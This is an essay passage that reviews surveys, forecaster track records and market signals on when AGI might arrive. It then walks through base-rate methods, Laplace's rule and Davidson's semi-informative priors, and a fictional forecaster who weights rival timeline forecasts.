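The researchers' combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions describe almost the same achievement, and random samples of the same researchers answered them, so the 69-year gap between the 50% dates probably doesn't reflect a real difference in expectations.

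Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference, but the two groups answered different questions. Those asked about occupations first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably name a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science.

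Sarma and colleagues give a different explanation, that full automation requires companies to deploy the technology as well as invent it. But both questions included instructions to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, though some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

A second gap appeared within each group. Half the people asked about HLMI gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of answers describe the same curve, but the first half's implied a 50% chance after 34 years and the second half's after 17. A plausible reason is that people take the numbers in a question as a hint about what is reasonable. Asking when the chance will reach 10% makes it sound as though that will happen fairly soon.

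### How many researchers gave a figure near zero

Averages hide the people who think AGI is very unlikely, because a few high answers can outweigh many low ones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers. The table shows the answers of people who were asked for a probability over a fixed period. In each row, 15% of respondents gave the first figure or lower, and 15% gave the last figure or higher.

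| What machines can do | Within | Low answer (15th percentile) | Median answer | High answer (85th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Every task | 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Every task | 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Every occupation | 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Every occupation | 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Every occupation | 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

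About 860 people gave probabilities for tasks. At least 15% of them, or roughly 130, put the chance within 10 years at zero. For 20 years, the 15th percentile was 4%, so at most about 130 people gave a figure below 1%, and probably considerably fewer did.

The answers about occupations were much lower. Of the roughly 390 people who gave probabilities, at least half put the chance within 10 years at zero, and at least about 60 put the chance within 20 years at zero. The mean answer for 20 years was 12%, compared with a median of 2%, because a minority gave high figures.

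A near-zero estimate for the next 20 years was rare among researchers asked about tasks but close to the norm among those asked about occupations. It looked even rarer when researchers had to name a year instead, as 85% of those asked about tasks said the chance of HLMI would reach 10% within 20 years.

Adamczewski combined all the questions and found that the median researcher gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of researchers gave less than 1% by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. He also checked how later papers used the survey. Of seven that quoted either main date, six mentioned only the one for tasks, so most of their readers saw 2047 but not 2116. Anyone who cites this survey against near-zero forecasts should give both dates.

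### Whether researchers keep moving their dates earlier

Researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, then to 2047 in 2023. Their 50% date for occupations first moved later, from 2136 to 2164, and then earlier, to 2116. Of the 18 smaller tasks that appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had a later date in 2023.

An older poll gave earlier dates, though for an easier milestone. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among the 170 who replied, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year, and only two did so for a 10% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. Few respondents ruled it out entirely even then, when AI could do very little, though two of the four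 groups came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. As the title indicates, opinion had moved toward earlier dates. One of the survey's forecasts, about mathematics, has already proved badly wrong.

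### Panels, websites and professional forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament between AI experts and superforecasters, now also runs a monthly panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. One question offered three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform anything. The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

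The institute presented these figures as the chances of each scenario, and critics objected for two reasons. First, respondents were asked which of the three would best match reality, so those who expected even less progress than the slow scenario had to assign their probability to it. Second, some readers thought the slow scenario already included abilities close to AGI, while others took it to mean AI that did parts of various jobs.

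The question also asked people to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario and everyone else a slower one would answer 23%, even though she was sure that most of her colleagues would think rapid progress hadn't happened. One panel member admitted to misdescribing the question after answering it, and someone at the institute agreed that the results needed the qualifier "best matching". The 23% is therefore some evidence that experts take very fast progress seriously, but it isn't their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030.

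Another dispute followed in February 2026, when the institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post left out the nuance in the full report.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. The stricter one requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind dropped from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026.

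A shift of that size is awkward for the forecasters as well as the sceptics. If forecasters expect their next revision to be towards an earlier date, they should make some of it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they had been reacting too slowly. The run could also be luck, and the researchers' dates have reversed direction before, which makes a permanent trend less certain.

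### Underestimates since 2022

The most thorough recent attempt to score these groups is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist who argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, compared his own and other people's forecasts with about 18 months of results. In the table, FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

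| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
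| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, by a little. He thinks a person would have done well by expecting whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months to happen in six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also did well. Events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as its scenario described, though it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

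The largest error is in the last row of the table. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to need about 30 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions each worth a million dollars. AI seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, 21 months later, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. A researcher with a lognormal forecast and a median of 30 years would have given a solution within two years about a 0.3% chance if the spread (σ) was 1, and only about 4% if it was 1.5. Todd had been more open to an early solution, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, but he calls his own figure "woefully off".

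Earlier forecasts of mathematical progress had the same fault. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Vox subtitled its report on the tournament "They were all wrong" (*A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress*, 2025).

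But some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked people to predict AI systems' test scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also nearly right for a test of AI research engineering and fairly close for a test of computer use, but it was 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test.

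That success depended a lot on when people answered the survey. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was still open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this score already exceeded what the median respondent before the announcement had forecast for a year later. People who answered after the announcement predicted the next year well.

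Older records are mixed too. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that the surveyed researchers had got the overall pace "just right". AI could write school essays by then but still couldn't fold laundry. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of AI publications and, to a lesser extent, some economic measures.

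### Promises that came too early

The founders of the field made the opposite mistake. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. That forecast was very similar to the ones people now argue about, and it was badly wrong even though Simon knew as much about AI as anyone alive.

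Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Three years later, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

Simon and Minsky weren't typical, at least by the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll from about 1972, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long AI would take to reach adult human intelligence. Just 1% said ten years, 17% said 20, and 19% said 50. The 25% who said longer than 50 years were the most accurate.

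Failed forecasts like Simon's contributed to the AI winters, which left researchers reluctant to speculate. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a conference where futurists discussed the intelligence explosion while the academics avoided the subject. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 100 of the 123 respondents to one question thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. It is too soon to know whether they were right, but this caution may be part of why researchers underestimated AI progress in the last few years.

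Some recent forecasts by AI company leaders have also failed. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, and within two years at the latest, but it didn't. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, AI was plainly not writing 90% of code across the software industry, though it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

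These two misses are very different in size. Amodei's is roughly in line with Todd's rule of six to 18 months. Musk's is about AGI itself, where the rule has no record of success. Some data support discounting company leaders' forecasts of next year's models by a factor of two or three. The nearest precedents for their AGI forecasts are Simon's and Minsky's, which were wrong by decades.

### From 18 months to 20 years

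People who expect AGI soon seem to have made better forecasts recently, since recent developments surprised them less. It is much less clear how far this advantage extends to a 20-year forecast.

The misses in Todd's table aren't independent. He traces many of his own to a single mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so anyone who made the same choice would have been too low on mathematics, programming and task length. Six misses may therefore amount to little more than one misjudgment about the trend.

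The error in a forecast for one milestone is also hard to apply to another. The researchers' forecast for a famous mathematics problem was too long by a factor of about 17. If their 2023 forecast for HLMI were too long by the same factor, the 24 years to 2047 would shrink to about 17 months, and HLMI would have arrived in early 2025. It did not, so mathematics was evidently a special case, probably because a computer can check a proof.

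However, most people on the panel, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster could therefore have done poorly on benchmarks but well on the measures that would show AI replacing workers. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals have kept hiring radiologists, whose job includes much else.

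When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first questions from its 2022 tournament, it found that more and less accurate participants didn't differ noticeably in their views on the chance of human extinction. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the short-run questions, though superforecasters did worse on AI. So their records don't settle which group is right about the next 75 years.

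A record of 20-year forecasts would be a better guide, but hardly any exists. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Simon's 1965 prediction and the 17% who answered "20 years" in Michie's poll count against optimists, but only weakly, because computers then were millions of times less powerful and few of the reasons people now give for expecting AGI applied.

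The recent misses are more useful as a test of particular reasons. Todd gave such a low figure for the Millennium problem partly because he expected a large gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights. The gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics. This removes a large part of the support for a sceptic's forecast of 1% if it depended on the same assumption. It doesn't weaken the case of a sceptic who relied on AI's inability to learn on the job over several months, because none of these forecasts tested that.

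### What interest rates imply

Financial markets also make a kind of forecast, and the people behind it lose money when they are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI, long-term interest rates would be much higher. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have even less. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer more to persuade anyone to lend. A standard formula puts it like this:

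real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (γ × growth in consumption)

The real rate is the rate after inflation, and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 20% a year should raise the real rate by about 18 percentage points. In early 2023, the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of around 1.5%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets expected neither explosive growth nor extinction in the next few decades. They supported this with survey data from many countries, in which higher growth expectations went with higher long-term real rates.

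This is decent evidence about investors who are confident that such AI is coming, but much weaker evidence about people who think it might be. Suppose a bond pays out once, in 30 years, and the payment would be worthless to its owner if transformative AI had arrived by then, because everyone would be either dead or immensely rich. If the chance of this is *p*, the bond loses a share *p* of its value, which raises its yearly interest rate over the 30 years by −ln(1 − *p*)/30.

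| Chance of transformative AI within 30 years | Largest rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 5% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

The real 30-year rate rose by about two percentage points during 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation. That is nearly as much as a 50% chance of transformative AI would add. When rates move this much for other reasons, nobody could tell from them whether investors see a 1% or a 20% chance of transformative AI. The low rates of 2023 are therefore strong evidence that investors were not 90% sure of transformative AI by 2053, but they don't support a near-zero estimate.

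Investors may also not have thought about the question. Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who knows better could make money by betting on higher rates, and that these bets would correct prices. But a bet on 30-year bonds can lose money for years before other investors agree, and most people can't borrow much against wealth they only expect to have. The winnings also aren't worth much to someone who ends up dead or surrounded by abundance, unless other investors change their minds well beforehand. Markets have been slow to react even to risks only weeks away. American share prices reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan. The theory also leaves out some influences on rates. For example, people who feared losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push rates down.

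Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried a more direct test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), looking at how American bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect transformative AI sooner, long-term yields should have risen. On average, they fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, had become less likely.

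It would be odd if impressive new models had convinced investors that growth would be slower. Investors may have expected something even better, since prices respond only to the difference between a release and the rumours about it. Or unrelated news may have moved bonds in the same weeks, a serious problem when there are so few major releases to study. The study period also ended before most of the progress that surprised forecasters. Repeating the study to cover the mathematical results of 2026 would be more informative, because hardly anyone had expected them.

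## Setting probabilities for 10, 20, 30 and 40 years

The forecasters' records don't settle who is right about the next few decades, but someone undecided between them can still set probabilities and find out which of their own assumptions those probabilities depend on. The method starts from history, adds forecasts that take account of current AI, weights them, and checks for contradictions. Dina, a fictional person, applies it at the end of 2026. She has some sympathy with each position but isn't ready to back any outright.

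### What counts as arrival

Dina forecasts when AGI will exist, whether or not anyone has put it to use. AGI here covers only cognitive work, so it doesn't require good robots. Every probability she borrows has to be for that same event. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4%, for example, is for a much more demanding event, so she can't average it with the others.

She also has to decide how to treat a deliberate halt to AI development. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume there won't be a major one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate includes a 30% chance that regulation derails progress, and removing that chance raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 0.6%. Dina assumes no halt because she wants to use her numbers to decide how much preparation is worthwhile, and a halt is one way people might prepare. If her probability were low only because she expected governments to stop AI, it would be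 a poor reason for governments not to prepare.

She can add halts back in later. Suppose she gives AGI a 44% chance of arriving in the next 20 years if there is no halt, and thinks there is a 20% chance that governments soon halt AI development until after 2046. Her overall probability is then 80% of 44%, or about 35%. A halt that began in the 2030s would lower it by less, since AGI might arrive first.

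Wars, recessions and shortages of chips stay in the forecast. Dina is setting aside only what people might do on purpose to stop AI.

### Laplace's rule

A simple place to start is the long record of failed attempts to build AGI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn a record like this into a probability. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. His rule of succession gives

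P(success next time) = (successes so far + 1) / (attempts so far + 2)

The extra numbers work as though the person had already seen one success and one failure, so the probability never reaches exactly 0 or 1.

For AGI, Dina can count each year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, as one attempt. There have been 70 failures and no successes, so its chance of arriving in 2027 is 1 in 72. If it doesn't arrive then, its chance for 2028 is 1 in 73, and so on. The chance that it doesn't arrive within ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 71/81, so the chance that it does arrive is 12%.

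That is too high, as Davidson (2021) argued in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the Open Philanthropy report whose figures Karnofsky compared with his own. Someone who had used Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. If they had counted months as attempts instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%, and nobody's forecast should depend on that choice. (The choice hardly matters now. Years and months both give about 22% for the next 20 years.)

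The deeper mistake is to treat past failures as the only reason for doubt. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about one more month. Most buildings last much longer, just as most ambitious research projects take much longer than a year.

### Choosing the first year's chance

Davidson's remedy was to replace the 50% with a more sensible starting rate. Statisticians call a starting probability a prior, and he called his "semi-informative" because they use some knowledge of how research usually goes but nothing about how AI works. If the chance in the first year was 1 in *X*, and *m* years have failed since, the chance for the next year is 1 in (*X* + *m*). The same cancelling as before then gives

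P(arrival within *n* years) = *n* / (*X* − 1 + *m* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. The table uses 70 failed years.

| Chance in the first year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 22% | 30% | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

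An easy way to choose *X* is to imagine being asked in 1956 how long AGI would take. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 means a 50% chance of success within 99 years. According to *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the main report, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 means a 25% chance of success in the first century of effort, 1 in 1,000 means 9%, and 1 in 3,000 means about 3%.

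Of the comparisons Davidson used to narrow this down, he most trusted the one with other ambitious technologies and discoveries that a serious scientific field had pursued. Physicists went from not knowing about the electron in 1895 to a theory of every fundamental force except gravity by the 1970s, and engineers went from the first powered flight to a moon landing in under 70 years. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, which suggests a first-year chance between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100. But he had picked successes, so he lowered his conservative estimate to 1 in 300 to allow for projects that failed and for AGI being unusually ambitious.

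Other comparisons mostly set upper limits. Perhaps only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed work and society as much as AGI would, which led him to a first-year chance below 1 in 130. A much higher rate would also be suspicious, because the same reasoning applied to every field with a grand goal would predict more revolutions than happen. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, though he doubted that proving a conjecture was much like building AGI. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess.

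For 2021 to 2036, that best guess gives a 4% chance of AGI. Counting attempts by the number of AI researchers instead of by years gave 8%, and counting by computing power gave 15%, because both were growing fast. He averaged the approaches, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and reached 8% by 2036, within a range from 1% to 18%. These figures are now of historical interest, since he made them before ChatGPT and six of their 16 years have passed.

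Dina uses 1 in 100. Although this is at the top of Davidson's range, it gives about twice the 20-year figure that 1 in 300 does, and Davidson's own figure rose by roughly that much when he counted researchers instead of years. The adjustment is crude, and someone else could defend half or a third of her 11%.

By this method, 70 years of failure add little to the case for a near-zero forecast, which may surprise people who think they show that AGI is far off. To get below 1% for the next 20 years, the first year's chance has to be under about 1 in 1,900. Someone who chose 1 in 2,000 would have given AGI a 0.99% chance in its first 20 years, and after 70 years of failure would give it 0.96% for the next 20. The failures barely change the forecast because this person never expected success so soon. Nearly all of their scepticism was there in 1956, when they would have given less than a 5% chance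 of AGI by 2056. That view isn't absurd. Davidson thought a first-year chance below 1 in 3,000 would be hard to justify, so there is a little room for a near-zero estimate within his outer limits, though none within the range he preferred.

### Whether years are like coin tosses

This method treats each year as a separate attempt with the same unknown chance of success, but research builds on earlier work. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, because it would have required decades of work on computers and algorithms that had not yet been done. Davidson discussed this objection at length in reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

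He conceded that the assumption is unrealistic but argued that it makes little difference. He tried models in which researchers had to complete several steps, some of them in a fixed order. The chance of success in these models was very low in the early years, but after 20 to 50 years it came within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is because the models don't specify how many steps remain, so researchers may need only one more.

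A sceptic who knows that several steps remain can get a much lower figure. Suppose AGI still needs some number of separate breakthroughs, people have sought each of them since 1956, and Laplace's rule applies to each. Then the chance of AGI within 20 years is 22% if one breakthrough is missing, 5% if two are, 1.1% if three are, and 0.2% if four are. So a person who can name four missing abilities can argue for a near-zero estimate even from Laplace's generous starting point. The weak point is the assumption that the breakthroughs are independent. Even if researchers had already made 997 out of 1,000 breakthroughs, that success would not raise the low estimated chance of making the last three. The calculation also counts 70 years of failure against a new problem, when researchers may have worked on it seriously for only five.

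The starting date matters less than one might think, provided early years count for less than recent ones. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 9% if the count starts in 1956 and 12% if it starts in 2000, around when computers with roughly the brain's power became affordable. Some people would start in 5000 BC, because humans have been trying to automate their work since the first cities. Counting every year since then equally as a failed attempt lowers the estimate to 0.2%, whatever the first-year chance. But a year in the Bronze Age brought very little technological progress by modern standards, and when Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the same 1 in 100 gave 4% to 5%.

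The method also can't represent events such as a war or a change of government, which could alter the chance of success from one year to the next. Another reviewer objected to reducing everything to one probability and would have kept a set of them, each with a degree of confidence. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) concludes that the choice of comparisons makes a very big difference to the results, so the formula's precision is not a reason to trust them.

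### Adding what is known about current AI

The biggest limitation, which Davidson chose deliberately, is that the estimate ignores how capable AI has become. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived. That person wouldn't know whether the best AI in 2026 could barely play draughts or could prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 2021 he thought the missing evidence should lower the estimate for the next few years, because AI systems were then so far from AGI.

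To account for the evidence, Dina can ask how much more likely that evidence is if AGI arrives within 20 years than if it doesn't. Her starting rate gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2046, or odds of about 1 to 8.5. Suppose she thinks that what AI has done so far, including its failures at open-ended work, is five times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The odds become 5 to 8.5, which is a 37% chance. If her starting rate had been 1 in 1,000, the same evidence would raise her probability from 1.8% to 9%.

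Nobody can measure that factor of five. But the same calculation can be run backwards, to see how strong somebody else must think the evidence is. Starting from Dina's 11%:

- a forecast of 0.5% for the next 20 years requires evidence about 24 times as likely if AGI is more than 20 years away
- a forecast of 65% requires evidence about 16 times as likely if it is closer than that
- a forecast of 99% requires evidence more than 800 times as likely if it is closer

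Evidence of that last kind is hard to find. Task lengths that double every few months are impressive, but it is easy to imagine them doubling for years in a world where AGI still needs a missing idea. Dina doubts that anyone has evidence 800 times as likely in one world as in the other. She also can't choose between a factor of 16 one way and a factor of 24 the other, so she doesn't stop at a single forecast.

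### Four forecasts and their weights

Dina writes a separate forecast for each view she takes seriously, giving the probability of AGI by each date if that view is right. She shouldn't adjust a forecast for the chance that its view is wrong, because the weights she gives the views will account for that.

Her near-zero forecast is for someone who thinks current methods lack several abilities and that replacement methods are decades away. The starting-rate forecast assumes the evidence from current AI cancels out. The broad forecast has a median of 12 years, like Ord's, but a somewhat narrower spread. The soon forecast has a median of two years and expresses more confidence than the real forecasts it resembles. Lifland's August interval for the automated coder, for instance, ran to 2070.

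| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2056 | By 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Starting rate (1 in 100) | 6% | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| Broad | 45% | 65% | 75% | 81% |
| Soon | 95% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| **Total with equal weights** | 36% | 44% | 48% | 51% |
| **Total with 90% on near-zero** | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% |

To combine them, she multiplies each forecast by the weight she gives it and adds up the results. With equal weights, the 20-year total is (0.5 + 10.6 + 65 + 99) / 4, or 44%. In the last row, she gives 90% of the weight to the near-zero forecast and divides the other 10% equally among the rest.

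Readers can choose their own weights, since there is no reason to think the four views are equally good. Equal weights just make the arithmetic easy to show. A reader who finds the case for a missing idea compelling might put 60% on the near-zero view and split the rest equally among the other three, which gives a probability of 24% for the next 20 years. A reader who thinks the soon forecast is far too confident could drop it and weight the other three equally, which gives 25%.

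A view's weight should reflect how well it has explained things so far. If Dina thinks AI's progress during 2026 was twice as likely under the broad and soon views as under the other two, she should double their weights relative to the others, which would raise her 20-year total to 57%. She has to judge the views on what they implied beforehand, because it is easy to adjust any theory of AI afterward to fit the mathematical proofs, and a theory shouldn't gain weight for that.

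Commenters on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a review of an older AI forecast, discussed another way to combine forecasts, which weights each estimate by its precision so that narrower estimates count for more. This works well for two measurements of the same thing, such as two readings of a patient's temperature, but badly for rival theories. If one forecaster says 2030, give or take five years, and another says 2070, give or take five years, precision weighting gives 2050, give or take three and a half years, even though both think arrival around then is extremely unlikely. Dina's method instead keeps a peak of probability around each date, which is right if one forecaster is badly wrong and she doesn't know which.

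### What a total below 1% requires

If Dina gives the near-zero forecast 90% of the weight, her total for 20 years is 6%, about 12 times the near-zero forecast. Nearly all of that 6% comes from the other views, which she would then think are probably wrong.

The three other forecasts average 58% for the next 20 years. If *w* is the weight on near-zero and the others share the remainder equally, the total is

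0.5% × *w* + 58.2% × (1 − *w*)

This is below 1% only if *w* is more than 99.1%, which leaves less than 1% of the weight for all the alternatives together, from the cautious starting rate to the AI Futures Project. Even if the near-zero forecast were exactly zero, it would still need more than 98% of the weight.

Changing the alternatives lowers the required weight on near-zero more. Someone who dismisses both the broad and soon forecasts, and gives all the remaining weight to the starting rate, needs to put 95% of their weight on near-zero. If they also think the starting rate should be 1 in 1,000, they need about 63%. So someone can hold a near-zero estimate without being 99% sure of one argument, but only by giving almost no weight to the view that recent progress brings AGI closer. Any very small probability faces the same difficulty, because the argument for it might contain an error.

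### Checking the result

Dina's four numbers come from guesses, so she should check whether she believes what they imply before relying on them.

She can start by looking at each decade separately. On equal weights, AGI has a 36% chance of arriving in the next ten years. If it doesn't, the chance for the ten years after that is 12%, since only 7 of the remaining 64 percentage points fall there. The following decades get 7% and 6%. She can then consider whether she believes AGI is so much less likely to arrive in the 2040s than in the years just ahead. A commenter on *A Bear Case*, a sceptical LessWrong post, gave one possible reason for such a drop, arguing that rapidly rising spending can drive progress only until about 2030, after which AI will depend on slower improvements in chips. If she sees no reason for so sharp a drop, she has probably given the soon forecast too much weight.

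The same check gives an odd result for the sceptical row. With 90% on the near-zero forecast, the chance of AGI arriving is 5% in the first decade, then 1.4%, 2% and 3.3% in the next three, each assuming that it hasn't yet arrived. Hardly anyone would choose that pattern directly, but it makes sense as a mixture of "very soon" and "not for a long time", because the first figure comes from the minority views and the last mostly from the near-zero forecast. The near-zero forecast's own chance per decade grows about thirtyfold between the first decade and the fourth, and a sceptic should be able to justify that by saying what they expect to change.

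Another check is to ask the question the other way round. Survey respondents who are asked for dates give answers that don't match the probabilities they give for fixed years, and Dina can expect to make the same mistake. So she covers up her table and writes down the dates by which she thinks AGI has a 10% and a 50% chance of arriving. Suppose she writes 2032 and 2045. Her equal-weight total reaches 10% early in 2028 and 50% in about 2062, so her dates imply a later start and a steeper climb than her table does. Neither set of answers is automatically right, but she has to revise at least one of them. If the dates are closer to her real opinion, she can move some weight from soon and near-zero to broad.

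She can also ask how she would bet. Ordinary bets about AGI are a poor guide, because money may be worth little to the winner once AGI has arrived. She can instead imagine that someone who knows the future will announce tomorrow whether AGI arrives by 2046, and that she must choose between two tickets. One pays $100 tomorrow if the answer is yes. The other pays $100 tomorrow if a ball drawn from an urn is red, when 44 of its 100 balls are red. If she clearly prefers the urn ticket, her probability is below 44%. A sceptic who says 0.5% can make the same choice with an urn in which one ball in 200 is red. If they prefer the AGI ticket, they actually think the probability is higher than 0.5%.

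Real bets are more useful for the near future, where the four views disagree and bets settle soon. Equal weights imply a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, almost all of it from the soon forecast. If Dina would happily offer odds of 20 to 1 against AGI by then, she should give the soon forecast less than a quarter of the weight.

### Five more years without AGI

Suppose it is the end of 2031 and AGI hasn't arrived. Whether that should lower one's estimate depends on what the forecast looked like beforehand. The LessWrong post *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* asks when years without AGI should start to have this effect. People sometimes assume instead that a forecast should always stay "20 years away", or that every quiet year brings the date closer.

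How far a forecast falls as years pass without AGI also depends on whether its deadline stays fixed. When Davidson assumed that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. Much of a drop like this comes from having fewer years left. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the chance of arrival by 2036 falls from 8.9% at the end of 2020 to 6.1% at the end of 2025, but the chance of arrival within the next 16 years falls only from 8.9% to 8.7%.

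The bigger change for Dina is in the weights. The soon forecast gave an 82% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2031, so it gave only an 18% chance to the actual outcome, five years without AGI. The near-zero forecast gave that outcome a chance of more than 99.9%. She multiplies each forecast's old weight by the probability it gave to that outcome, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

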